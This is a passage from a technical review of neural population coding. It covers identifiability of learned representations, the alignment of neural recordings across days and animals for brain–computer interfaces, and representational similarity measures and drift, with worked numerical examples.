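where ψ₊ is the similarity between the reference and the positive example in the embedding, and ψᵢ is its similarity to the i-th negative example. With three negative examples and all similarities at 0, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the similarity to the positive example rises to 2 and the others stay at 0, the loss falls to −0.90.

With position and direction as labels, CEBRA arranged rat hippocampal activity in a smooth loop, and a decoder estimated position from the embedding with a median error of 5.8 centimetres. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the labels, the embedding had no clear structure and the error was 44.7 centimetres. This shows that the method can't produce a loop from activity unrelated to the labels. As with any readout, though, the neurons may encode a variable correlated with position rather than position itself.

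A version of the method that used only time gave an embedding similar to the one based on position. This is better evidence, because the network was trained without data on the rat's position. This version still favours variables that change slowly, because it treats moments close together in time as similar, so it could miss a variable that changes quickly.

The loop is a safer finding than any of the axes, because a continuous, invertible distortion can stretch or bend a loop but can't turn it into a line or a sphere. Using a topological test, Schneider and colleagues found a single loop both with behavioural labels and with time alone. When they shuffled the labels, the points scattered over a sphere.

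### Short recordings

Identifiability theorems describe what unlimited data would determine, but a recording contains a limited number of trials, and the feature that distinguishes the true axes may be too weak to measure. ICA depends on the difference between the sources' average fourth power and the Gaussian value of 3. With 200 independent samples from a Gaussian variable, the standard error of the estimated average is about 0.35. Sources with a true value of 3.3 would be hard to distinguish from Gaussian ones, and their estimated axes would be nearly arbitrary. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.05. Successive moments in a neural recording resemble one another, so 10,000 video frames provide much less information than 10,000 independent samples.

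A method can also do well on its training task without recovering the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues tested an earlier form of nonlinear ICA that learns by predicting which segment of a recording each sample came from. On data they built so that one variable was enough to predict the segment, the method predicted accurately but didn't separate the sources. In theory, it has to learn the exact probabilities of the segments, which requires separating the sources, but a finite sample provided little training signal for this.

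To check whether a recording determines the axes, researchers can fit the model to random halves of the trials, with different random starting points, and compare the solutions after removing the transformations that the theorem allows. If the axes disagree, the recording doesn't determine them, even if the theorem guarantees that unlimited data would. If they agree, they are reproducible, though axes from PCA can pass this test without being the true ones.

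| Assumption | What remains undetermined, even with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Linear mixing, Gaussian latent variables | Any rotation of the axes; enough neurons fix the subspace |
| Linear mixing, independent non-Gaussian sources | Order, sign and scale |
| Linear mixing, sparse sources | At best order, sign and scale, under further conditions |
| Nonlinear mixing, independent sources, unordered samples | Almost everything, since infinitely many sets of sources fit |
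| Nonlinear mixing, independent non-Gaussian sources with strong dependence over time | Order, and a monotonic rescaling of each source |
| Nonlinear mixing, labels that change the latent variables' distributions enough | Usually order and a nonlinear rescaling of each variable, which may lose its sign; a linear mixture if only Gaussian means change |

### Networks trained to predict

With an artificial network, researchers can repeat the training and know exactly how the last layer produces the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this knowledge to prove a result about classifiers and about language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models give each possible output y a probability

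p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the activity vector of the last hidden layer for input x, g(y) is the weight vector for output y, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. If we compare two outputs a and b, the sum cancels:

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

Suppose two trained models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output for every input. The left side is the same for both, so each pair of outputs gives one linear equation connecting the models' activity vectors, f(x) and f′(x). If the layer has M units, M suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for f′(x). The solution is f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

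The pairs are suitable if their difference vectors g(a) − g(b) point in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 outputs. With fewer outputs, some changes in activity would leave the predictions unchanged. Language models easily have enough outputs. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of units in its last hidden layer.

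If the condition holds, a linear probe that works on one model has an exact counterpart on the other, but angles and distances can still differ. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart, but if A multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the angle shrinks to less than 6 degrees. A claim that two concepts point in similar directions may therefore be true of one model and false of another that makes identical predictions. Because A can also mix all the units, the result doesn't support comparing unit 7 in one model with unit 7 in the other.

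Two training runs never give exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. In a classifier with two units in its last hidden layer, the classes' weight vectors can point in different directions around a circle, with the activity for each image near the vector of its class. A second model can have the classes in a different order around the circle, with the activity for each image still near the vector of its class. For each image, both models give almost all the probability to the same class. They differ only in how they divide the small remainder among the other classes, and this remainder shrinks towards zero as the weight vectors get longer.

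Nielsen and colleagues measured the difference between such a pair's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. As they lengthened the weight vectors, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the two representations, after the best linear match, stayed at or below 0.001. Roeder and colleagues' proof still holds because it uses unweighted log ratios. If an output has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other, its log probability differs by 6.9, but it adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence.

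The paper's example from real training is less extreme. Two networks trained to classify small photographs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The representations had an average correlation of 0.55 after the best linear match. But the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were very different. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem's, that equally good networks can have different representations. These networks also had only two units in the layer, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes.

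Nielsen and colleagues propose another measure of the distance between predictions, which gives unlikely outputs more influence. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so this bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.00065 for a layer with 768 units. None of the photograph classifiers met the limit of 0.25 for two units. In simulations, wider networks had more similar predictions by this measure and more similar representations, so the representations of larger models may be more similar than the bound implies.

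Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, from which the later layers compute the output nonlinearly. If training fixes the network's outputs, two runs have the same activity in an earlier layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most

c√(2L + L²).

Here c doesn't depend on the model, and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is zero if these layers preserve distances exactly, but it can reach 0.14c at L = 0.01 and 0.46c at L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure in practice. Their theorem also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, so it doesn't resolve the objection about nearly equal predictions.

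They then use ICA to remove the rotation, which makes the axes reproducible apart from their order and signs. To match the axes to the variables that generated the data, they must assume that the process that produced the data also roughly preserves distances. In an autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells, ICA separated biological differences from technical differences between batches of images, and the model then generalised better to new data. That improvement is evidence that the axes correspond to something real, which agreement between training runs could not have shown.

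## Align recordings from different days

Factor analysis can return different axes on different days even when no neuron has changed, but a rotation removes the difference. Electrodes left in the brain for months create a larger problem, because an electrode that records one neuron in January may record its neighbour in March. The activity vector then has the same number of entries, but they come from different cells. Alignment addresses both problems by fitting a map from one session's activity to the coordinates of another, so researchers can compare the sessions or apply an old readout to new activity.

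Researchers can fit different maps between sessions depending on what the sessions share. If they have tracked the same neurons, the axes already correspond, and a map only describes how the code changed. If the neurons differ but the animal made the same movements, they can pair the activity from matching movements. Without matched movements, they have to rely on electrodes that still record the same cells, or on the overall distribution of the activity.

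| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Activity for matching conditions | A rotation or reflection | Leaves changes of size or shape uncorrected |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Trials matched moment by moment | Two linear maps and a list of correlations | Hides any linear change in the code |
| Factor-analysis stabilisation | Unlabelled activity, with some electrodes unchanged | A rotation or reflection of the latent variables | Turns the whole code if it trusts the wrong electrodes |
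| Distribution matching | Unlabelled activity | A linear or nonlinear map | Can pair the wrong conditions |

### Rotating one day onto another

Let X and Y hold the average activity on Monday and Friday, with one row per condition and one column per neuron or latent variable, after subtracting each column's mean. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖², with RᵀR = I.

The constraint allows R to rotate or reflect the points but not to stretch them. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY). Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximizes tr(RᵀXᵀY). The singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals the sum of the diagonal entries of S, each multiplied by the matching diagonal entry of VᵀRᵀU. This matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed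 1, and the sum is largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

Suppose two latent variables have these values for four directions of reach:

| Direction | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Left | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Up | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Down | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

XᵀY has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and the solution R has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R is a quarter turn that maps all four of Monday's points exactly onto Friday's. To use Monday's readout on Friday, an analyst multiplies Friday's activity by Rᵀ to undo the rotation.

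If Friday's responses to up and down had been half as large, R would still be the same quarter turn, but the aligned points for up and down would miss their targets. This error would show that the code had changed by more than a rotation.

Researchers can use the averages to align single trials. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* reports fitting the transformation to the average activity for each type of gesture and then applying it to every attempt. Its version of Procrustes also allows a shift and a uniform change of size. With many sessions, researchers can fit each one to a consensus pattern instead of choosing one session as the reference. *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* describes this method, which is called generalised Procrustes analysis.

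### Two years of reaching

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows any linear map, including ones that stretch, and it typically uses the full time course of each movement. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, applied it to recordings from six monkeys that moved a handle from a central position to one of up to eight targets. The recordings came from 137 days in total and spanned three weeks to two years per monkey. Arrays of 96 electrodes recorded from the primary motor cortex, premotor cortex (which helps plan movements) or somatosensory cortex.

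The researchers first reduced each day's activity to a few latent variables with PCA, using ten for the primary motor cortex. They then selected equal numbers of reaches to each target and put them in the same order, so that row t of both days' matrices referred to the same moment of the same kind of reach. Call these matrices L_A and L_B. CCA proceeds in three steps:

1. Write each matrix as L = QK, where the columns of Q are uncorrelated and have equal size. This removes differences in variance between the latent variables, and any correlations between them.
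2. Take the singular value decomposition Q_AᵀQ_B = USVᵀ. The diagonal entries of S are the canonical correlations, sorted from largest to smallest.
3. Compute the maps M_A = K_A⁻¹U and M_B = K_B⁻¹V. The product L_B M_B M_A⁻¹ expresses day B's activity in day A's coordinates, ready for day A's decoder.

The second step repeats the Procrustes calculation on standardised variables, so CCA hides changes that Procrustes would leave visible. If Friday's responses to up and down were half as large, both canonical correlations would still be 1. The map would double the weak responses and their noise.

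In one monkey's motor cortex, the canonical correlations between days averaged 93 per cent of those between two sets of trials from the same day. Without alignment, they averaged 38 per cent. The comparison covers only the four strongest of ten correlations, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Results were similar for the other three motor cortex implants. A linear decoder of hand velocity fitted on one day was almost as accurate on aligned activity from another day as a decoder fitted on that other day, even when the days were two years apart. Decoders that used the electrode signals directly became much less accurate.

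The researchers used recordings from premotor cortex to predict which target a monkey was about to reach for. In one example with eight targets, where chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent, a classifier fitted on the same day was right 73 per cent of the time. A classifier from another day was right 54 per cent of the time with alignment and 23 per cent without it, so alignment recovered most of the lost accuracy. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, extended the method to recordings spanning 1,106 and 871 days from two people who imagined reaching.

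CCA depends on matching trials. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out that no rotation can correlate two signals whose time points don't correspond, and that everyday movements rarely have clear beginnings and ends. CCA works best when the animal repeats a laboratory task in nearly the same way each time.

### Electrodes that stay the same

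A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands for a cursor or a robot. Its user may be unable or unwilling to repeat the same few hundred reaches every morning. Factor-analysis stabilisation removes the need for this by matching electrodes across days instead of trials. Each day, the algorithm fits factor analysis to unlabelled activity, which gives every electrode a row of weights on the latent variables. If some electrodes still record the same cells with the same tuning, their rows should differ between days only by an arbitrary rotation or reflection of the axes, which Procrustes analysis can estimate.

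Suppose three electrodes have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) on the first day. Later the third electrode loses its neuron and picks up another, with weights (1, −1). Factor analysis may return the later weights of all three electrodes on axes rotated by 45 degrees, as (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, −1.41). Matching the first two electrodes to their first-day weights recovers the rotation exactly. It also gives the third electrode's new weights in the old coordinates, so its new neuron can contribute to the old readout. If the algorithm also treated the third electrode as unchanged, the best-fitting rotation would be wrong by 45 degrees, and so would every estimated direction.

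Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, tested this method while monkeys controlled a cursor with their recorded activity. The monkeys regained proficient control after severe and abrupt changes in the recordings, and the method worked across multiple days. It could outperform recalibration with known targets. It also worked when the activity contained little information about the cursor's direction. This is expected because the method computes the rotation from the electrodes' shared activity, not from how that activity relates to movement.

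The method works only while enough electrodes stay unchanged to give the algorithm something reliable to match. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* adds that a Procrustes map can't correct nonlinear changes.

### Matching clouds of points

Distribution matching looks for a map f that makes the distribution of the new day's activity vectors resemble the reference day's. It doesn't require matched trials or unchanged electrodes. The simplest version matches the mean and covariance, but this doesn't determine the rotation, as in factor analysis, so f must also match finer details of the distribution. In adversarial methods, one network transforms the new activity while a second learns to distinguish it from the reference activity. Training continues until the second network can no longer reliably tell them apart.

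An alignment can match the distributions of activity from two days perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose reaches to the right, up, left and down evoke the activity (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a person makes each reach equally often. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and four reflections all map this set of four points onto itself, so the distribution alone can't determine which one is correct. If the algorithm picks the 90-degree rotation, it maps the activity for "up" to (−1, 0), and the old readout sends the cursor left whenever the person wants it to go up.

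Having the person reach for some targets more often than others can resolve this ambiguity. If 40 per cent of reaches go right, 30 per cent up, 20 per cent left and 10 per cent down, any of the wrong rotations or reflections puts the wrong share of the points in at least two places. But this assumes that the shares stay the same from day to day. If the person spends Friday scrolling down a long document, the algorithm may correct for the change in behaviour as if the code had changed, and rotate "down" onto "right".

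The order of the activity over time can also help. Suppose activity rises quickly and fades slowly during a reach to the right, and does the reverse during a reach to the left. A half turn would then match the points but not how activity moves between them. This works only if the dynamics lack the same symmetry. Under any rule of the form zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ, if a path z satisfies the rule then so does −z, so linear dynamics alone cannot exclude a half turn.

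*Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025) presents NoMAD, a nonlinear method of this kind. A recurrent network, whose state at each moment depends on its previous state, learns the dynamics of the reference day. A separate alignment network then maps the new day's recordings so that the latent variables have the same distribution as on the reference day. In an offline test, the method decoded a monkey's wrist force across 20 sessions spanning more than three months, without any new labels. Offline tests use stored recordings, so they can't show how a user would react to the decoder's errors.

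### Months of use by people

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on recordings from a man with two 96-electrode arrays in his motor cortex, who had controlled a cursor in 73 sessions over five years. The directions that linear decoders used to read movement typically differed by 41 degrees within one session and by 71 degrees after one to two weeks. Average firing rates also changed, enough to push the cursor steadily to one side almost as strongly as the user's greatest effort could. Subtracting the new averages fixes that part of the problem.

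For the other part, the researchers fitted a decoder on one session and tested it on a later one. They measured the squared correlation between its output and the correct movement, as a percentage of what a newly fitted decoder achieved. They included only the 239 pairs of sessions in which correcting the averages already worked tolerably well. Correcting the averages alone reached a median of 78 per cent, while factor-analysis stabilisation, an adversarial network called ADAN and the researchers' own method, PRI-T, reached about 90 per cent. These last three methods all failed when the decoding directions had turned by more than roughly 90 degrees.

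PRI-T infers from the cursor's path which target the user was moving towards, then refits the decoder to the inferred targets, without aligning the neural activity. If the cursor moves steadily towards the top right corner, the target is probably there. The method relies on the fact that, in every session, people move the cursor towards things they want to select.

Since every method failed on large changes, Wilson and colleagues tried splitting them into a chain of small daily updates. They tested this in a simulation in which the code drifted for 60 days. When refitting used known targets, the simulated user reached a target in 1.5 seconds on average. Chained PRI-T did equally well. Chained stabilisation took about twice as long, and in some sessions the cursor was uncontrollable.

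Errors accumulate when each day's recording is aligned to the day before. If each daily rotation is wrong by a random 5 degrees, the typical error after 60 days is 5 × √60, or about 39 degrees, and you can't tell from matching Tuesday to Monday that Monday was already wrong. PRI-T can recover because the user watches the screen and steers the cursor back when it goes the wrong way. PRI-T can then infer the target from the corrected path.

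The man then used the system in several sessions over one month without recalibration with known targets. PRI-T consistently gave faster control than stabilisation, which varied a lot and often did no better than a fixed decoder with updated averages. The fixed decoder's time per target fell from 6.8 seconds on day 14 to 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because his neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern. These results cover only one person and one month, but a simulation in which the code only drifts further away may make the problem look harder than it is.

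A fixed decoder has worked for longer with electrocorticography, which records from the surface of the brain. *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold* reports more than seven months of control over a robotic arm and hand without recalibration. The patterns for different imagined movements kept their relative distances while their overall location in activity space shifted from day to day. Such a shift is much easier to correct than a rotation. Because each surface electrode sums the activity of many thousands of neurons, as Wilson and colleagues note, the result doesn't imply that the individual neurons were stable.

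In that study the patterns also became easier to distinguish with practice, which an alignment could hide. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that as a participant learned to type with a BCI, the path of the activity through its space became shorter, and this shortening accompanied faster typing. A map that adjusts the size of each day's activity to match the first day would remove the change the researchers wanted to measure.

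Engineers can also train one decoder on many sessions before using it on a new one. A common design gives each session its own input layer, which maps that day's electrodes onto a set of shared units, and uses the same later layers for every session. On a new day, engineers need to fit only the input layer. This still aligns the new recording to a reference, the shared layers, so fitting the input layer requires either labels or some other way to exclude wrong rotations. Training on many days may also make a decoder less sensitive to the kinds of change that occurred across those days. According to Wilson and colleagues, decoders designed to be robust have so far only postponed recalibration.

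### From one animal to another

CCA can also align recordings from different animals, which share no neurons, because it requires only that their movements match. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) aligned motor cortex recordings from three monkeys that performed the eight-target task. Across 126 pairs of sessions from different monkeys, the canonical correlations were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from one monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity predicted another monkey's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey's own activity.

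The similarity also held while the monkeys were only planning a movement, so signals from the moving arm can't explain all of it. It held too in a less regular task with up to 29 kinds of reach. Correlations were lower between four mice that reached for a joystick, and their movements were also more variable.

A paralysed person can't supply the muscle recordings needed to train a decoder of muscle activity, so *From monkeys to humans* proposes training the decoder on a monkey and aligning the person's latent signals to the monkey's.

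This result limits what alignment can show about drift. If the activity of two monkeys can be aligned this well, good alignment between January and March in one monkey is weak evidence that it kept its original code. The score might be just as high if its motor cortex had lost that code and found a new solution to the same task.

Safaie and colleagues argue that similar behaviour doesn't automatically produce alignable activity. They trained recurrent networks to make the same reaches while adding a penalty,

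α(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²),

where each c is a canonical correlation with a previously trained network. As they raised α, the networks' activity became less alignable while their reaches stayed nearly the same. This shows that other solutions exist. But the networks found these solutions under pressure to be different, so the experiment doesn't tell us how often a brain would arrive at one by itself.

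### Agreement that comes from the map

A flexible map can make unrelated recordings appear to match. Suppose two days each have ten latent variables and only 20 matched time points. After subtracting the means, each day's variables span ten of the 19 remaining dimensions, so the two sets must share at least one dimension. CCA will then give a canonical correlation of exactly 1, even for random numbers. With 1,800 time points, the number of dimensions no longer forces this overlap, although a smooth signal has far fewer than 1,800 independent time points.

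Aligning condition averages is even riskier. Eight averages, with the overall mean removed, span at most seven dimensions. An unrestricted linear map between two sets of ten latent variables can generally fit them exactly, even after the target labels are shuffled, so a perfect score isn't evidence that the alignment is correct.

One remedy is to require the linear map to be orthogonal, which in ten dimensions reduces its free parameters from 100 to 45. Safaie and colleagues repeated their main analysis with Procrustes and obtained largely similar correlations, so CCA's extra freedom did not produce them.

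Shuffled controls measure how much agreement the map produces by itself. Safaie and colleagues shuffled the targets and also took their time windows from random parts of the session, and the real correlations were far higher. This control is weak because the random windows also destroy activity that all reaches share, such as a general rise as the arm starts to move. A stricter control shuffles the targets but keeps the timing, so only activity specific to each target can separate the real data from the shuffled data. In the task with 29 kinds of reach, shuffling the kinds lowered the correlations.

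Held-out data test whether the map predicts anything new. Safaie and colleagues divided one animal's trials into three sets, used the first to fit the alignment, the second to train the decoder and the third to test it, and found a negligible loss of accuracy. The result therefore did not come from fitting noise in particular trials. Leaving out whole conditions is a harder test. In the quarter-turn example, an analyst could fit R to the reaches right, left and up, then predict Friday's activity for reaches down. The prediction would fail if the activity for down had changed unexpectedly, whereas a flexible map fitted to all the conditions might have fitted that change too and hidden it.

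To test whether CCA would align activity even when it shouldn't, Gallego and colleagues multiplied the latent variables in each trial by a cosine wave that lasted as long as the trial. This kept the activity for different targets in separate clusters but changed its time course. Canonical correlations and decoding accuracy both fell. In another control, they simulated neurons whose activity depended only on the direction and speed of the hand, using tuning curves fitted to the real neurons on each day. The simulated activity aligned less well than the real activity, so tuning to these two variables explains only some of the alignment between days. A richer model of tuning might explain more.

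### New neurons or changed neurons

Alignment can't show whether an electrode is recording a new neuron or the same neuron has changed. If the electrode's activity follows a latent variable with a weight of 1 in January and −0.5 in March, the same alignment works whether the neuron is new or changed.

Gallego and colleagues compared spike shapes and the intervals between spikes to check which neurons persisted, and found that turnover in the recorded neurons could explain much of the change in tuning. Their argument for stable latent dynamics depends on this finding. Recording a new sample from an unchanged population alters the latent variables only linearly, so a linear map can undo the change, whereas a nonlinear change in the network would leave a mismatch. But CCA also undoes any linear change in the neurons themselves. They acknowledge this and say that it is difficult to judge how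 likely such a change is.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases better if they can match some of the neurons between days. They can fit the alignment to the other neurons, then estimate each matched neuron's weights on the aligned latent variables. If a neuron's weights differ between days by more than the noise floor, the neuron has changed relative to the rest of the population. This method would still miss a change that affects all the neurons in the same linear way, because the alignment would remove it.

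Peters and colleagues tracked the same cells across days, so recording different neurons can't explain why the code needed a rotation, except where cells were matched incorrectly. When an electrode loses a neuron, a downstream cell still receives that neuron's spikes through the same synapse, so no correction is needed. The downstream cell's input changes only if the neurons themselves change.

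## Compare the geometry of codes, and ask what single neurons add

Researchers don't need a fitted map if they compare relations within each recording, such as the distance between the activity vectors for two stimuli. These distances can be computed for any population, so researchers can compare them across days, animals or networks without matching neurons. The pattern of distances is called the representational geometry.

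### Distances instead of neurons

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the average activity vector for each stimulus, f(i), and measures the distance between every pair:

d(i, j) = ‖f(i) − f(j)‖.

The analyst puts each recording's distances in a table with one row and one column per stimulus, then correlates the entries of one table with those of another.

Suppose two neurons respond to three stimuli at these rates:

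| Stimulus | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| A | (15, 10) | (13, 14) |
| B | (10, 15) | (6, 13) |
| C | (5, 10) | (7, 6) |

Neuron 1 fires least for C on Monday and least for B on Friday. Neuron 2 responds only to B on Monday, but responds strongly to both A and B on Friday. Both tuning curves have changed, but on both days the responses to A and C are 10 apart, and the response to B is 7.07 from each of them. Friday's points are Monday's points rotated by 53 degrees around the baseline, (10, 10). Rotating them around the origin instead would require neuron 1 to fire at −6 spikes per second for B, which is impossible.

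Noise complicates the measurement in two ways. A given distance is easier to detect along a quiet direction than along a noisy one, so Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, recommend the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = [f(i) − f(j)]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [f(i) − f(j)],

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. For two nearby stimuli, this is the linear Fisher information multiplied by the square of the difference between them. Noise in the averages also makes every distance too large. With 100 neurons and a noise variance of 1 in each average, squared distances are too large by 200 on average, so a poor recording can look like a change in geometry. To remove this bias, analysts can compute the difference between two stimuli separately in two halves of the trials and take the product of the two differences. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on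 average.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with similarities instead of distances. Let X hold the activity in one recording, with one row per stimulus, after subtracting each neuron's mean. The matrix K_X = XXᵀ then holds the product of every pair of activity vectors, and

CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖),

which lies between 0 and 1. Shape distances scale both sets of points to the same overall size, use Procrustes to turn one onto the other, and measure what is left over.

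The table below shows these measures for the rotation and for a second change, in which neuron 1 stays the same and neuron 2 becomes ten times less responsive, firing at 10.5 instead of 15 for B. For comparison, it also includes CCA and neuron matching, which pairs the neurons one to one and averages the correlations between their tuning curves. The Procrustes row gives a similarity, s, related to the shape distance d by d² = 2 − 2s.

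| Measure | What it ignores | Rotation | Weaker neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Order of neurons, rotation, shift, overall scale | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | The same | 1 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes | The same | 1 | 0.89 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shift | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron matching | Order of neurons, each neuron's mean and scale | 0.59 | 1 |

Only neuron matching detects the rotation. RSA misses the weaker neuron because A and C are still the furthest apart and the other two distances are still equal, and a correlation between three distances can't detect anything else. A larger set of stimuli would reveal the change. Many neuroscientists also build their tables from correlations between activity vectors rather than distances. A rotation can alter those correlations, so what RSA ignores depends on which measure the table uses.

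### What a similarity score implies about readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that several of these scores are averages over decoding tasks. They assign a target value to each stimulus, fit a linear readout of the targets from each population, and measure how well the outputs agree. If the targets are random and uncorrelated, the average agreement, suitably normalised, equals CKA when the fit penalises large weights and the average squared canonical correlation when it penalises only large outputs.

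Such an average can hide a large change in one readout, as the weaker neuron shows. Three stimuli allow only two independent distinctions, A against C and B against the other two. Weakening the neuron doesn't affect the first readout, but it reduces the output of the second to a hundredth of its former size, because the signal and the penalised weights fitted to it are both a tenth as large. CKA is still 0.95 because strong outputs dominate the average, and CCA remains at 1 because its readout can use weights of any size. If an experimenter cares about one distinction, it's better to compare the readouts for that distinction directly, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for hypothesis-driven work.

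Procrustes is stricter, as Harvey and colleagues prove that a small shape distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse isn't true. On their normalised scale, where the largest possible distance is 1.41, a distance of 1 allows an average squared difference between readouts of 0.5 to 1.5 if K_X and K_Y differ in effectively two dimensions. If they differ in 50, the range is 0.02 to 0.06, partly because the largest possible difference also shrinks, from 2 to 0.08.

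None of these scores shows which variables produce the agreement. If every animal in a set of pictures is large and every object is small, a network that encodes size and one that encodes whether something is alive can have identical distance tables. The scores also depend most on the features a network represents most strongly. *Representation Biases* warns that this could bias comparisons between models and brains, because models represent some features more strongly than others. It notes that simple linear features tend to dominate the activity of large language models, though the models also represent many nonlinear features weakly.

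A low score is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues cite recurrent networks with different architectures that solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) ignores geometry and counts two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. By that definition, a representation and a nonlinearly scrambled version of it are still similar if the scrambling is invertible, even if no linear readout could undo it.

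Geometry captures more than Fisher information, which depends only on distances between the responses to neighbouring stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two neurons whose activity moved along a line as the stimulus changed, then bent the line into a fold without changing its length. Neighbouring stimuli were as easy to distinguish as before, so the Fisher information stayed the same. But stimuli on opposite sides of the fold became easier to confuse, and the mutual information fell.

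### Geometry that outlasts tuning

Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, looked for stable geometry in the Allen Brain Observatory recordings, which Sadeh and Clopath also used. The calcium-imaging data cover nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of mice that saw the same natural film in three sessions on different days. The researchers divided the film into short time bins and correlated the population's activity in each bin with its activity in every other bin, which gave one similarity matrix per session. Over days, the activity vectors for the same bin became less alike, but the similarity matrices stayed as strongly correlated as before.

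Single neurons changed mostly in how much they fired overall. Correlations between firing rates fell with time in all six areas, while correlations between tuning curves showed only a modest trend. Each area had its own characteristic matrix, so the matrices did not simply reflect which film frames look alike. A classifier could use the matrices from one group of mice to identify the areas in another group.

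To measure stability over days, Deitch and colleagues pooled neurons from many mice into "pseudo-mice", which had about ten times as many neurons per area as a single mouse. The matrix was more stable when they included more neurons, so the result is strongest for a population that no single brain contains. Eppler and colleagues' study of the auditory cortex has the same limitation, because they pooled the 1,000 most active neurons from 12 animals. They found that the similarities between responses to 15 pure tones stayed largely stable while single neurons drifted. Recordings across the mouse cortex by Peters and colleagues also had stable similarities between places.

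Averaging may explain much of this stability, even if neurons don't coordinate their changes. Each entry of a similarity matrix is an average over neurons. If every neuron independently acquired a new tuning curve at random from the same distribution, the matrix would change only by sampling error. That error is around 0.1 for a correlation across 100 neurons and 0.01 across 10,000.

Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, see this as a practical advantage, because recording a large enough sample each day removes the need to find the same cells again. They point out that small changes coordinated across many neurons affect the matrix more than large changes in single neurons. Stable geometry is therefore evidence against coordinated changes that would make responses to different stimuli more or less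 similar, but not against independent turnover.

Deitch and colleagues also measured how similar the neurons' tuning curves were to one another. These similarities changed over days, even though the similarities between responses to different stimuli stayed the same. Any decoder that identifies neurons by their usual partners, like the one Micou and O'Leary simulated, has to track that change.

We also don't know how widespread stable geometry is. Eppler and colleagues list the olfactory cortex among the areas where tuning drifts, but their examples of stable similarities come from the motor, visual and auditory cortices and the hippocampus. Geometry can also change during learning. In some of the network models that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues review, training reshapes the similarity matrices to suit the task.

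A frozen readout can fail even when the geometry is perfectly stable. On Monday, an experimenter could detect stimulus B by checking whether neuron 2 fired above 12. On Friday, the same test would also accept A, although no distance has changed. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that a readout must undo the rotation to perform as well as before. Conversely, a frozen readout can keep working when the geometry changes. If activity moves from (10, 10) to (14, 6), a readout that sums the two signals still gives 20, but the distance from a stimulus at (5, 5) grows from 7.1 to 9.1.

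### What might hold the similarities in place

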